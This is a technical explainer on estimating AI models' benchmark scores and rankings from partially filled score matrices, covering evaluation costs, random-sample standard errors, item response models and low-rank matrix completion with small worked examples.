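# Ranking AI models from partial benchmark results: coverage, item response models and matrix completion

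## The score matrix and the cost of filling it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, prompts or tasks, called items, on which developers and outside evaluators score AI models. It may hold fewer than a hundred items or many thousands. The simplest way to compare models is to run all of them on every item. That has become expensive, so evaluators often run a fraction of the items and estimate the results on the rest. Researchers call this efficient benchmarking, benchmark compression or benchmark prediction. Evaluators use it to estimate what a model would have scored on the full benchmark, how the models would have ranked, or both.

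All the methods start from a score matrix, a table with a row for each model, a column for each item (or each whole benchmark) and a score in each cell. In the invented example below, 1 is a right answer and 0 is a wrong one. The evaluator has run half the cells. The other half are in round brackets and show the scores the models would have got, which the evaluator never sees.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | True full score | Average of measured cells |
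|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1) | 1 | (1) | (1) | 1 | 0 | 83% | 67% |
| B | 1 | (1) | 1 | 1 | (0) | (0) | 67% | 100% |
| C | (1) | (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0) | 50% | 33% |
| D | (1) | 0 | (1) | 0 | (0) | 0 | 33% | 0% |

In *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, Kang (2026) defines coverage as the number of measured cells divided by the total number of cells. Here it is 12 out of 24, or 50%.

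Reconstruction error is the gap between the estimated and the true values of the cells. Suppose the evaluator fills each of a model's empty cells with the average of that model's measured cells, so A's three empty cells get 0.67 and B's three get 1. Across the twelve filled cells, the root mean squared error is 0.67 and the median absolute error is 0.5. Both are very large for scores that run from 0 to 1. The estimated full scores are off by 17 points for two models and 33 for the other two.

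Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, and equals 1 when they are identical. The estimates rank the models B, A, C, D, while the true order is A, B, C, D. Kendall's tau is based on how many pairs of models are in the right order. Here five of the six pairs are right and one is wrong, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Spearman's rho, which is based on how far each model has moved in the ranking, is 0.8. The order is nearly right even though no estimated score is within 15 points of the true one. But when the true scores of several models are half a point apart, errors of only one point can change their order.

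### What the cells cost

In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models on 77 computer tasks, such as repairing a broken scientific analysis, with up to three hours for each task. They estimated that one pass through the benchmark cost about $285 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 and about $30,581 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They used list prices with no discount for cached input, so actual bills would be lower. The estimates add up to roughly $56,000 for the whole matrix, and GPT-6 Astra's row accounts for more than half of that.

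Cells in the same row also differ in cost. Running GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $101 on tasks it solved and $664 on tasks it did not, because a failing agent tends to keep working until time runs out and each step resends a longer history. Across the 15 models, between 83% and 99% of the money went on tasks the model never solved. Running half the cells therefore may not halve the cost.

One pass is also seldom enough, because an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Running 9 models on 9 benchmarks once for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000, and eight repeats would cost about $320,000, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Developers also pay again each time they change a prompt or the software around the model. A pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming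 tasks, costs only several hundred dollars, but *EarlyEval* (2026) points out that a development cycle can involve dozens of passes.

### Holes everywhere, or one short row

Published benchmark scores for AI models form a matrix that is mostly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks and found 7.6% of the cells filled. They then merged near-duplicates and dropped models and benchmarks with few scores, which left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and 2,604 scores, a coverage of 23.3%. This raised coverage without any new evaluations, so a coverage figure partly reflects which models and benchmarks were kept. Every Eval Ever, a shared store of evaluation results, is also sparse. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, found results for 15% of its model–benchmark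 pairs, and 59% of the pairs of models had no benchmark in common.

Inside a laboratory, the matrix usually has rows for historical models, already evaluated on most or all of the columns, and a row for a new model with a few measured cells. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026) work in this setting in *CollabEval*, as do Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*. In one experiment, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao had the full results of 30 historical models and ran each new model on 5% of the items.

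Coverage can mislead here. If A, B and C in the example had complete rows and D had two measured cells, coverage of the whole matrix would be 20 out of 24, or 83%, but D's row, the one that matters, would be only one-third full. The two cases also differ in how the measured cells are chosen. With a new model, the evaluator chooses which cells to run and can choose them at random. The cells in the public record weren't chosen at random. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that in their own matrix, popular models have scores on popular benchmarks. This pattern breaks an assumption behind the standard guarantees for filling in missing cells.

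### Items or whole benchmarks in the columns

An item-level matrix has one column per item, and most of its cells hold a 1 or a 0. Some benchmarks give partial credit instead. On 30 of the tasks that Li and colleagues ran, the average score was 0.22 under pass-or-fail marking and 0.65 with credit for intermediate steps.

In a benchmark-level matrix, each column is a whole benchmark and each cell is one overall score, typically an average over hundreds of items. Averaging mostly cancels out the luck of single items, but it also hides which items the model got wrong. The scores may also come from different test conditions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite differences of more than 5 points on the same benchmark from changing only the testing software. No method can be expected to predict a published score more closely than two careful testers would agree on it.

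The estimation task depends on what the matrix's columns represent. Helm and colleagues distinguish between a new model that has answered a few of a benchmark's items and one that has answered none, whose score must be estimated from its results on other benchmarks. An empty cell in a benchmark-level matrix is usually the second case. Methods for the first case need other models' item-by-item results, which are scarcer than overall scores because most evaluators publish only a single accuracy figure.

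### The average over a random sample

The baseline is to run the model on n randomly drawn items and use its average score on them as the estimate of its full score. This needs no results from other models, and it is unbiased, which means that the errors cancel out over many draws.

Its typical error is easy to work out. A single right-or-wrong answer from a model with true accuracy p has variance p(1 − p), and averaging n independent answers divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result, the formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for items of this kind:

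standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a model's true accuracy is 80%, testing it on 100 items gives a standard error of 4.0 percentage points, and testing it on 1,000 items gives 1.3. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, so after 100 items the evaluator knows the score to within about 8 points. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

The formula assumes that the items come from an unlimited supply of similar ones, which suits Miller's aim of measuring the underlying skill. If an evaluator only wants the score on one benchmark of N items, the standard error is smaller because the number of items is finite. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by multiplying the standard error by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where n is the number of items run. The corrected error falls to zero when all N items have been run,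 but after a tenth of a large benchmark the correction removes only about 5% of the error.

The standard error of a model's estimated score depends mainly on the number of items it is run on, and much less on their share of the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra solved 48% of the 77 long tasks. Running it on eight of them, about a tenth, would have cost about $3,200 at its average price and left a standard error of 17 points, even with the finite-population correction. Running a model on a tenth of a 10,000-item question set gives a standard error below 2 points.

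Miller also warns about related items. Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may miss them all. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error that accounted for this grouping was three times the one that treated the questions as independent.

Random sampling is harder to beat than the number of papers on item selection would suggest. Ling and colleagues compared it with several published selection methods on 70 benchmarks. With 10% of the items, random sampling missed the full score by an average of 3.2 points on text benchmarks and 5.5 points on agent benchmarks. One selection method, ZipBench, did marginally better on text (3.0) and marginally worse on agents (also 5.5 after rounding), and the others did worse on both. Their own method, which draws many random subsets and keeps the most representative,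 had errors of 2.7 and 4.8. Bowyer and colleagues report clearer gains from regression when they have at least 30 historical models to learn from, so how much a method improves on random sampling depends on how much past data is available.

Random sampling does have a weak spot, which is the occasional bad draw. If all models take the same sample and it happens to be easy, they all score too high together. Ling and colleagues show that the size of this common shift depends on ρ, the average correlation between models' results across items. With many models, its standard deviation is about √ρ times the standard error of one model. At ρ = 0.25, for instance, it is half as large, and testing more models does not average it away. A common shift spoils every score and leaves the order alone. In the worked example each model had its own sample, so B could overtake A just by drawing none of the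 two hardest items. (The chance that two models swap places needs a calculation of its own.)

### What other models' results add

B's cell under item 6 is empty. B answered all three of its items correctly, which suggests that it would get item 6 right too. But A and D both tried item 6 and failed, which is evidence about the item and therefore about B's empty cell. Every method more ambitious than the random-sample average relies on this kind of evidence.

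Even a crude use of it helps in the example. Filling each gap with the average of the measured cells in its column changes the estimated scores to 69% for A, 67% for B, 42% for C and 33% for D. The order is now correct, and the root mean squared error of the filled cells drops from 0.67 to 0.37. The example was built to show this improvement, and column averages ignore how able each model is, whereas serious methods estimate both the ability of each model and the difficulty of each column.

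The idea works because models resemble one another. They share architectures and training data, and some learn from the outputs of others, so they tend to fail on the same items. The resemblance can be partial. Fisch and colleagues imagine a new model that behaves like one earlier model on mathematics and like another on creative writing. A good method would use each earlier model for the tasks where the new one resembles it.

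The benefit is largest when the new model has been run on very few items. Helm and colleagues tested a method that compares models by the content of their answers, using 18 tasks from HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a suite of tests from Stanford. With one item per task, the plain average missed the true score by 29 points and their method missed it by 14. With eight items per task, the plain average was more accurate, missing by 9 points compared with 11 for their method. On a second collection of tasks, their method's lead shrank from 15 points with one item per task to 2 points with eight.

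### From BIG-bench to HELM

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) ran an early large test of the idea on language models in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*. They took 56,143 results from BIG-bench, a collaborative collection of tasks, covering 51 models from six families, and tested how well they could predict a result from the others. They treated the problem like product recommendation in an online shop, with models as customers and tasks as products. Their simplest predictor added up an overall average, an effect for the model and an effect for the task.

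The best predictors, a small neural network and a set of decision trees, explained more than 95% of the variance in results held out at random. This slightly overstates their accuracy, because when they predicted a model's score with two worked examples in the prompt, the training data could include the same model's scores with one and with three. Ye and colleagues therefore set a harder test, hiding all results of whole model families on whole sets of tasks, and the share of variance explained fell to 86%. That is still high, and the harder test is closer to what an evaluator with a new model faces. They also searched for small sets of tasks from which to predict results on the rest. Eight well-chosen tasks worked as well as the 24 in BIG-bench Hard, a popular subset chosen for difficulty, and so did 16 tasks drawn at random.

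Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, studied how to reduce the cost of evaluation while preserving model rankings. Evaluating one model on HELM could cost more than $10,000 or take more than 4,000 GPU hours. Using the scores of 37 models, they found that a tenth of the items per scenario (HELM's word for a group of related tests) gave nearly the same ranking as the full set. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, tests a new model on 20 items, then on 50, 200, 1,000 and finally all of them, continuing only while the model still seems to be in contention for a higher rank. It therefore ranks strong models more precisely than weak ones. On seven new models, this cut computation by up to 200 times and gave ranks close to the full ones. Neighbours in the ranking often changed places even when every item was used, so the full ranking was itself imprecise.

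Ye and colleagues looked for tasks to leave out, while Perlitz and colleagues advise against dropping whole scenarios and prefer to use fewer items within each. Their conclusions don't necessarily conflict, because the two papers handle omissions differently. Perlitz and colleagues rank models only on the scenarios that remain, so a dropped scenario no longer affects the ranking. Ye and colleagues use other models' results to predict the missing ones, which makes leaving out a task much less risky.

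Agent benchmarks have not allowed savings as large as Flash-HELM's. Hugging Face puts the reduction that keeps rankings intact at 100 to 200 times for older question-and-answer benchmarks and at 2 to 3.5 times for agent benchmarks. Part of the reason is that agent benchmarks have fewer items to cut. A hundredfold reduction would leave 650 of the roughly 65,000 items in HELM's core scenarios, but less than one task from a benchmark of 77 long tasks.

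## Item response models: estimating ability and difficulty from incomplete results

When AI models have run on different items, a low average score can mean either a weak model or a hard set of items. Item response models separate the two by estimating each model's ability and each item's difficulty at the same time. They come from educational testing, where pupils often take different versions of an exam. Georg Rasch published the simplest one, now called the Rasch model, in 1960.

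### The logistic function and the logit

The simplest predictor that Ye and colleagues tried on BIG-bench added an effect for the model to an effect for the task. Such sums can come out above 100% or below zero. Item response models do their adding and subtracting on an unlimited scale, then turn the result into a probability with the logistic function:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

σ(0) is 0.5, σ(1) is 0.73, σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(3) is 0.95. The inverse function is the logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the odds. Adding 1 to the logit always multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. This raises a 50% chance to 73%, but an 88% chance only to 95%.

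### One ability, one difficulty

The Rasch model, also called the one-parameter model, is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − b_j)

where p_ij is the chance that model i answers item j correctly, θ_i is the model's ability and b_j is the item's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A model with ability 0.5 has chances of 0.82, 0.62 and 0.38 on items with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1.

This formula gives a stronger model a better chance on every item, so it can't describe a model that is ahead of another in mathematics but behind it in law. Ranking by Rasch ability can differ from ranking by accuracy only when models have taken different items, because when all models have taken the same items, estimated ability depends only on the number of right answers.

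### Discrimination and several abilities

Some items separate strong models from weak ones better than others do. The two-parameter model gives each item a discrimination, a_j:

p_ij = σ(a_j(θ_i − b_j))

If two models have abilities of 0.5 and −0.5 and an item has difficulty 0, their chances of answering it correctly are 56% and 44% when a_j is 0.5, and 73% and 27% when a_j is 2. Many papers write the same model with a_jθ_i + d_j in the brackets, where d_j = −a_jb_j.

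Right answers on highly discriminating items now count for more, so two models with equal accuracy can have different abilities. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) fitted a version with a third item parameter, the minimum chance that even a very weak model gets the item right. Among more than 3,000 models, 23% to 31% ranked more than ten places higher or lower by ability than by accuracy. The accuracy ranking isn't wrong, and an evaluator who wants to rank models by their score on the full benchmark has to convert the abilities back into scores.

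The multidimensional model gives each AI model K abilities instead of one:

p_ij = σ(a_j1θ_i1 + … + a_jKθ_iK + d_j)

Here θ_ik is model i's k-th ability, and a_jk is how strongly item j depends on it. A word problem might depend on both mathematics and reading.

The number of abilities needed per model varies with the data. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, fitted item response models to the results of 172 AI models on 22 datasets. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn right answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly drawn wrong one. On hidden cells, one ability per model gave an AUC of 0.83. Using a separate ability for each dataset, and so 22 times as many abilities, raised it modestly to 0.87.

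The gain was larger in She and Lin's *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), which studied one data-analysis agent that Meta's developers kept revising. She and Lin had 574 past runs of a 519-question benchmark and used the earlier half to predict scores in the later half. With 100 questions per run, chosen to suit the model being fitted, the average error was 2.92 percentage points for the model with one ability and 1.97 for the model with several. Random sampling had an error of 2.94, so the one-ability model barely improved on it at that size.

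Estimating extra parameters also requires results from more AI models. Truong and colleagues found no benefit from adding discrimination or a floor, probably because 172 models were too few. Li, Tang and colleagues report very poor fit for tinyBenchmarks, an earlier method that estimated up to 15 abilities from 395 models.

### Fitting the model to the measured cells

Fitting means finding the abilities and item parameters that make the observed answers most probable. Each measured cell contributes p_ij if the answer was right and 1 − p_ij if it was wrong. Multiplying these contributions gives the likelihood, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

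log L = Σ [ y_ij ln p_ij + (1 − y_ij) ln(1 − p_ij) ], over measured cells only

where y_ij is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Empty cells don't appear in the sum, so the analyst doesn't have to fill them in first. This is legitimate if the cells are missing at random, meaning that whether a cell is empty doesn't depend on its unseen value once the observed data are taken into account.

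The Rasch model fits best when the expected number of right answers in each row and each column (the sum of the probabilities in its measured cells) equals the actual number. The computer adjusts abilities and difficulties until the two numbers match in every row and column.

The sets of items that different models took must also overlap enough, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in the review *Item Response Theory*. If one group of models took only items 1 to 3, another took only items 4 to 6, and the second group scored lower, its models could be weaker or its items harder. Two models don't need an item in common, though, if other models with overlapping items link them.

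The data don't fix the scale of the abilities and difficulties. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the two-parameter model, so does doubling the abilities and difficulties and halving the discriminations. Analysts usually fix the scale by giving the abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so an ability of 0.5 has meaning only relative to the other models in the same fit. Li, Tang and colleagues fitted 5,600 items from HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, in 50 batches, each with its own scale. They aligned the scales using the models, which had answered every item. When each model has several abilities, the analyst can also rotate the axes without changing any prediction.

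There are two main ways to treat the abilities. Joint maximum likelihood estimates each one as a separate unknown number. Marginal maximum likelihood assumes that they follow a bell curve and averages over it while estimating the item parameters. According to Chen and colleagues, joint estimates of the item parameters are wrong on short tests however many test takers there are, but the two methods converge when there are many test takers and many items. For suitably constrained joint estimates from a complete matrix, the error in the probabilities shrinks with the square root of the number of models or the number of items, whichever is smaller. With 100 models and 10,000 items, then, adding items won't help much. To evaluate a new model, an evaluator normally keeps the item parameters estimated from the historical models and estimates only the new model's ability.

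### Items that every model passes or fails

In the worked example of the previous section, two models tried item 6 and both failed, so the expected number of right answers in that column must be zero. No finite difficulty achieves this, since σ is always above zero. Making the item harder always improves the fit a little, so the estimate goes to infinity. For an item that every model passes, it goes to minus infinity. Similarly, B got all three of its measured items right and D got all three wrong, so neither has a finite ability estimate.

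A prior prevents this by penalising extreme values. With a bell-curve prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the analyst subtracts θ_i²/2 from the log-likelihood for each ability and b_j²/2 for each difficulty. A model's estimated ability then equals its number of right answers minus the number expected. In the worked example, item 6 gets a difficulty of 0.62, the highest of the six, and a wider prior would have put it higher. Two failures aren't enough to distinguish a hard item from an impossible one, or from one with a mistake in the answer key.

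Some researchers drop such items instead. Truong and colleagues removed questions on which all the responses were identical, and Li, Tang and colleagues also removed items that more than 95% of models passed. Dropped items still count towards the benchmark's score, so they have to be added back when calculating it. If every model passes a tenth of the items, a model that gets 60% on the rest scores 64% overall.

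### From ability to a full score

To predict a full score, the evaluator averages the modelled probabilities over all N items:

predicted score of model i = (p_i1 + p_i2 + … + p_iN) / N

For the model with ability 0.5, this is (0.82 + 0.62 + 0.38)/3, or 0.61. Where the model has already answered an item, the evaluator can use the actual answer in place of the probability, as She and Lin do. In the worked example, the Rasch model with the priors above gives:

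| Model | Estimated ability | Predicted full score | Average of measured cells | True full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 65% | 67% | 83% |
| B | 0.82 | 83% | 100% | 67% |
| C | −0.33 | 37% | 33% | 50% |
| D | −0.87 | 15% | 0% | 33% |

The average error falls from 25 points to 16, mainly because the priors make the estimates for B and D less extreme. B still wrongly ranks above A, which did not happen with the column averages. Twelve answers are too few to estimate four abilities and six difficulties.

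Larger matrices help, but a good estimate of ability doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the score. On ARC, a set of science questions, Li, Tang and colleagues compared about 89 items chosen to be informative about each model with 100 random ones. Using the chosen items instead of the random ones reduced the error in ability from 0.183 to 0.084, but slightly increased the error in predicted accuracy, from 2.9 points to 3.2. Predicting accuracy requires the right probabilities on hundreds of items the model was never tested on, so any systematic mistake in the item parameters directly affects the predicted score.

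### When the answers are not independent

Multiplying the cells' probabilities together assumes that a model's answers are independent given its ability, which psychometricians call local or conditional independence. Once the ability is known, whether the model gets one item right should not help predict whether it gets another right. Questions that share a passage, like DROP's, can violate this assumption, as can questions on a topic that one model knows unusually well.

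The result is that extra items add less information than they seem to. Suppose that every pair of items has a correlation of ρ left over after ability is accounted for. The variance of an average over n items is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent items, so they are worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large n gets, this never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.01, 100 items are worth 50 and 1,000 items are worth 91. A fit that ignores the correlation would understate the standard error from 1,000 items by a factor of 3.3. Repeating one item is the extreme case. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the formula to language models that rate the same item again and again, and finds ten ratings worth between one and two independent ones.

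To check the independence assumption, analysts subtract the predicted probability from each answer and correlate what is left for every pair of items. On five benchmarks, Li, Tang and colleagues found average correlations from 0.002 to 0.011, and at most about 2% of pairs exceeded 0.20 on an adjusted version of the measure. They conclude that independence holds reasonably well. That seems right for most pairs, but small correlations add up across a long test. If every pair of ARC's 839 items had the average correlation of 0.011, the items together would be only as informative as about 82 independent ones. This figure is rough because correlations vary between pairs and averages this small are hard to measure. Where the leftover correlation comes from a shared skill, adding another ability to the model can account for it.

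### The same problem as one-bit matrix completion

Matrix completion fills in missing cells by assuming that a few hidden factors explain the whole matrix. In the one-bit version, each observed cell holds only a yes or a no. The chance of a yes in cell (i, j) is σ(X_ij), where X is a hidden matrix of real numbers and σ converts each number to a probability. The aim is to recover X, or the probabilities, by assuming that X has low rank.

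The two-parameter model has this form, with X_ij = a_jθ_i + d_j. The whole matrix X is the product of a table with two columns (the abilities and a column of ones) and a table with two rows (the discriminations and the d_j), so its matrix rank is at most 2. The problem is constrained because the column of ones is fixed and the discriminations can't be negative. With K abilities instead of one, the matrix rank is at most K + 1. The matrix of probabilities generally doesn't have low rank, because σ is nonlinear. *A Spectral Approach to Item Response Theory* (2022) notes that a common method for one-bit completion, which alternates between improving the row factors and the column factors, is exactly joint maximum likelihood.

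Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) use this link in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*. Their method is a majorization-minimization algorithm, which replaces a hard function with a series of easier ones that lie above it. In its standard form it works like this:

1. Start from a guess for the abilities and item parameters, and compute X_ij and p_ij for each measured cell.
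2. Give each measured cell a working value of X_ij + 4(y_ij − p_ij). If X_ij is 0.5, so that p_ij is 0.62, a right answer gives 2.0 and a wrong one gives −2.0.
3. Fit the discriminations, then the d_j, then the abilities to the working values by least squares, keeping the discriminations at zero or above.
4. Repeat until the fit stops improving.

The 4 comes from the logistic curve, which gives each cell's loss (its negative log-likelihood) a curvature of p(1 − p), and this never exceeds 1/4. A parabola with curvature 1/4 that is tangent to the loss at the current guess therefore lies on or above the loss everywhere, so any step that reduces the parabola's value also reduces the loss.

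On six benchmarks with 2,211 models and between 541 and 12,032 items, the method was 41 to 86 times faster than the fastest alternative. In simulations, its estimates were about as accurate as those of the best alternatives. The standard R package, mirt, failed to converge on four of the six benchmarks, which Qu and colleagues attribute to data problems such as items that nearly all models answered the same way. Their proof that the method converges assumes that the estimates stay bounded. An item that every model passes would violate this assumption unless the analyst limits the estimates.

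The link also lets evaluators use existing theory, within limits. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) extends its guarantees to matrices with very many empty cells, but only if the cells are missing completely at random. *Statistical Inference for Noisy Incomplete Binary Matrix* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) does not require random sampling and still derives the distribution of the errors, which analysts need for error bars.

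### Predicting difficulty from the question

Normally, a new question's difficulty can't be estimated until many models have answered it. Truong and colleagues instead predict difficulty from the question's content. They use Meta's language model Llama-3-8B to turn each question and a short description of its dataset into 4,096 numbers, and predict difficulty as a weighted sum of those numbers. They therefore fit one set of weights instead of a separate difficulty for each of 217,268 questions. They call this amortized calibration, because the work of learning the weights is spread over all the questions, including later ones. Across the 22 datasets, the predicted difficulties fitted the answers about as well as difficulties estimated in the usual way.

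In another test, they estimated a model's ability from 50 questions and predicted its answers to 50 others. The Rasch model reached an AUC of 0.78, while the plain average got 0.50. This comparison favors the Rasch model because the plain average gives every question the same probability, so it can't rank one model's questions and always scores 0.5. A fairer test used deliberately easy or hard sets of 100 questions. The ability estimates stayed close to their full-dataset values, but the plain averages often didn't.

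They also predicted a model's ability without running it, from the amount of computation used to train it. Using 67 models whose training computation was known, they got an AUC of 0.82 on models and questions left out of the fit.

*LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (Shang, Tang and He, 2026) combines question content with several abilities per AI model, using 11 scenarios from the same collection. The Rasch model puts the AI models in the same order on every question, so knowing the text can't improve that order. Modeling several abilities lets the order vary with the question's content, and the paper's method ordered models on unseen questions better than the Rasch version did. It had no consistent advantage over a simpler regression on the same text features. The paper also reports the 90th percentile of AUC across questions, which describes the questions where the method did best rather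 than a typical question.

Transfer between scenarios was much weaker. Predictors trained on one scenario and tested on another often had an AUC close to 0.5, or chance, for ordering questions by difficulty. An evaluator can use text to roughly estimate the difficulty of new questions of a familiar kind, but still has to run some models on an unfamiliar benchmark.

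## Low-rank matrix completion: how missing scores are filled in and why it can fail

Item response models suit cells that hold a right or wrong answer. Many score matrices hold other numbers, such as partial credit or a model's overall percentage on a benchmark, and low-rank matrix completion works on these too. It estimates a few hidden factors from the measured cells and uses them to compute the empty ones.

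### Matrix rank and hidden factors

Suppose that one number describes each AI model, another describes each benchmark, and every score is the product of the two. If model A's number is twice model B's, then A's whole row is twice B's row. Such a matrix has rank 1. With two factors, each model and each benchmark has two numbers:

score_ij = u_i1 v_j1 + u_i2 v_j2

Here u_i1 is how much model i has of the first factor, and v_j1 is how much benchmark j depends on it. The matrix rank is the smallest number of factors that reproduces every cell exactly. The additive model, ability minus difficulty, gives a matrix of rank at most 2. Real scores contain noise, so no small number of factors fits them exactly, and matrix completion relies on the assumption that a low-rank matrix comes close.

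Film recommendation made the method popular. *Regularization methods for learning incomplete matrices* (Mazumder, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2009) describes the Netflix competition, in which 480,000 viewers had rated 1.2% of the possible viewer-film pairs. The hidden factors in these ratings might be genres, with each viewer liking some more than others.

In a low-rank matrix, a new model's row is a weighted sum of earlier models' rows. Fisch and colleagues use this to predict a new model's score on a prompt from the earlier models' scores on the same prompt. They estimate the weights from the few scores measured for the new model.

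A rank-r matrix with m rows and n columns has

r(m + n − r)

free parameters. The factors consist of r(m + n) numbers, but r² of these are redundant. At rank 1, for instance, doubling every model's number and halving every benchmark's leaves all the scores unchanged. A matrix of 30 models by 200 items has 6,000 cells but only 229 free parameters at rank 1 and 456 at rank 2. The additive model also has 229.

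Candès and Tao (2009), in *The Power of Convex Relaxation*, point out that infinitely many matrices of the right rank, r, can fit the data when there are fewer measured cells than free parameters. Even when there are enough measured cells in total, every row and column needs at least r of them.

### Repeated singular value decomposition

A singular value decomposition rewrites a complete matrix as a sum of rank-1 layers:

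Z = d₁u₁v₁ᵀ + d₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each layer multiplies a pattern across the models (u) by a pattern across the columns (v). The singular value d is the size of the layer, and the number of non-zero singular values is the matrix rank. The decomposition needs a complete matrix, so Soft-Impute, the algorithm of Mazumder and colleagues, alternates between guessing and decomposing:

1. Keep the measured scores and put the current guess in the empty cells, starting with zero.
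2. Compute the singular value decomposition.
3. Replace each singular value d_k with max(d_k − λ, 0).
4. Rebuild the matrix, take its values in the empty cells as the new guess, and repeat until the guesses settle.

The number λ sets the strength of the regularization, which penalizes large fitted values, as the priors do in item response models. The penalty removes the small layers, which are mostly noise, and shrinks the large ones. Mazumder and colleagues start with a large λ and lower it in steps, beginning each run from the previous solution. The analyst can then choose the λ whose solution best predicts measured cells hidden from the fit. A variant, Hard-Impute, keeps the largest few layers at full size and drops the rest.

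Here is a small block to try it on:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | ? |

With zero in the empty cell, the singular values are 0.42 and 0.28. Subtracting λ = 0.1 from each gives 0.32 and 0.18, and the rebuilt matrix has 0.014 in the empty cell. Further rounds raise this value to 0.10, where it stays.

That is a poor prediction. B beat A on benchmark 1, and A scored much higher on benchmark 2 than on benchmark 1, so B should probably score above 0.4. Soft-Impute shrinks everything towards zero, which is a very low score rather than a neutral guess. Subtracting averages before completing a matrix helps because zero then means "average".

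### Nuclear-norm minimization

The obvious aim is to find the matrix of lowest rank that fits the measured cells. But Candès and Tao report that no known method can do this in practical time once a matrix has more than about ten rows and columns. Candès and Recht (2008), in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, solve an easier problem:

minimize d₁ + d₂ + … subject to z_ij = x_ij in every measured cell

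where x_ij is the measured score and z_ij the fitted one. The sum of the singular values is called the nuclear norm. Minimizing it is a convex problem, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. The regularization lies in the choice among all the matrices that fit. The one with the smallest nuclear norm tends to have few layers.

In this form the method reproduces every measured score exactly, noise included, and Mazumder and colleagues argue that this will almost always overfit. Soft-Impute solves a version that tolerates some error:

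minimize ½ Σ (x_ij − z_ij)² + λ(d₁ + d₂ + …), summing over measured cells

A small nuclear norm doesn't guarantee a low rank. In the block above, the only rank-1 completion has 1.2 in the empty cell, and its nuclear norm is 1.30. Putting 0.1 there gives a rank-2 matrix with a nuclear norm of 0.70, so minimizing the nuclear norm fills the cell with 0.1. Minimizing the nuclear norm and minimizing the rank give the same matrix only under certain conditions, which are the subject of the classical theory.

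### Alternating least squares with offsets

Zeng and Papailiopoulos use a third algorithm on their matrix of public benchmark scores. It predicts each cell as

x̂_ij = g + a_i + c_j + u_i1 v_j1 + … + u_ir v_jr

where g is the overall average, a_i is how far model i's average lies above it, and c_j is the same for column j. The factors only have to explain what the offsets leave over, such as a model's being unusually good at coding for its general level. The steps are:

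1. Rescale each column to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Compute the offsets from the measured cells and subtract them, which leaves a residual e_ij in each measured cell.
3. Start with random column factors. Holding them fixed, fit each model's factors to its residuals by least squares, with a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared factors.
4. Hold the model factors fixed and fit the column factors in the same way. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the fit settles.
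5. Average the predictions from several random starts and undo the rescaling.

Alternating between the two sets of unknowns helps because they are multiplied together. With one set fixed, each step is an ordinary regression with a single solution. The whole problem can still have several local solutions, so the method averages the results from different starting points.

With one factor, step 3 has a simple formula:

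u_i = Σ e_ij v_j / (Σ v_j² + λ), summing over model i's measured cells

Suppose a model has one measured cell, with a residual of 0.3 in a column whose factor is 0.1. Without λ, the model's factor would be 0.3/0.1, or 3. With λ = 0.1, it is 0.27. The penalty therefore keeps a model's predictions close to its offsets when it has few measured cells, but they can move further away when it has many. This penalty acts like a nuclear norm penalty on the fitted product, because the nuclear norm of a given product equals half the smallest possible sum of its squared factors.

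The offsets can also be biased, because they are plain averages of the observed scores. If only strong models have run a benchmark, a strong model will look average on it.

### When the theory guarantees recovery

Candès and Recht proved that nuclear-norm minimization recovers a low-rank matrix exactly, with high probability, if the scores are free of noise and three other conditions hold.

Low-rank matrix completion requires the measured cells to be a uniformly random sample of all the cells, which public scores are not. Chin, Khubchandani and colleagues (2025) note in *N²-Bench* that Soft-Impute can fail when the scores themselves affect which ones are missing.

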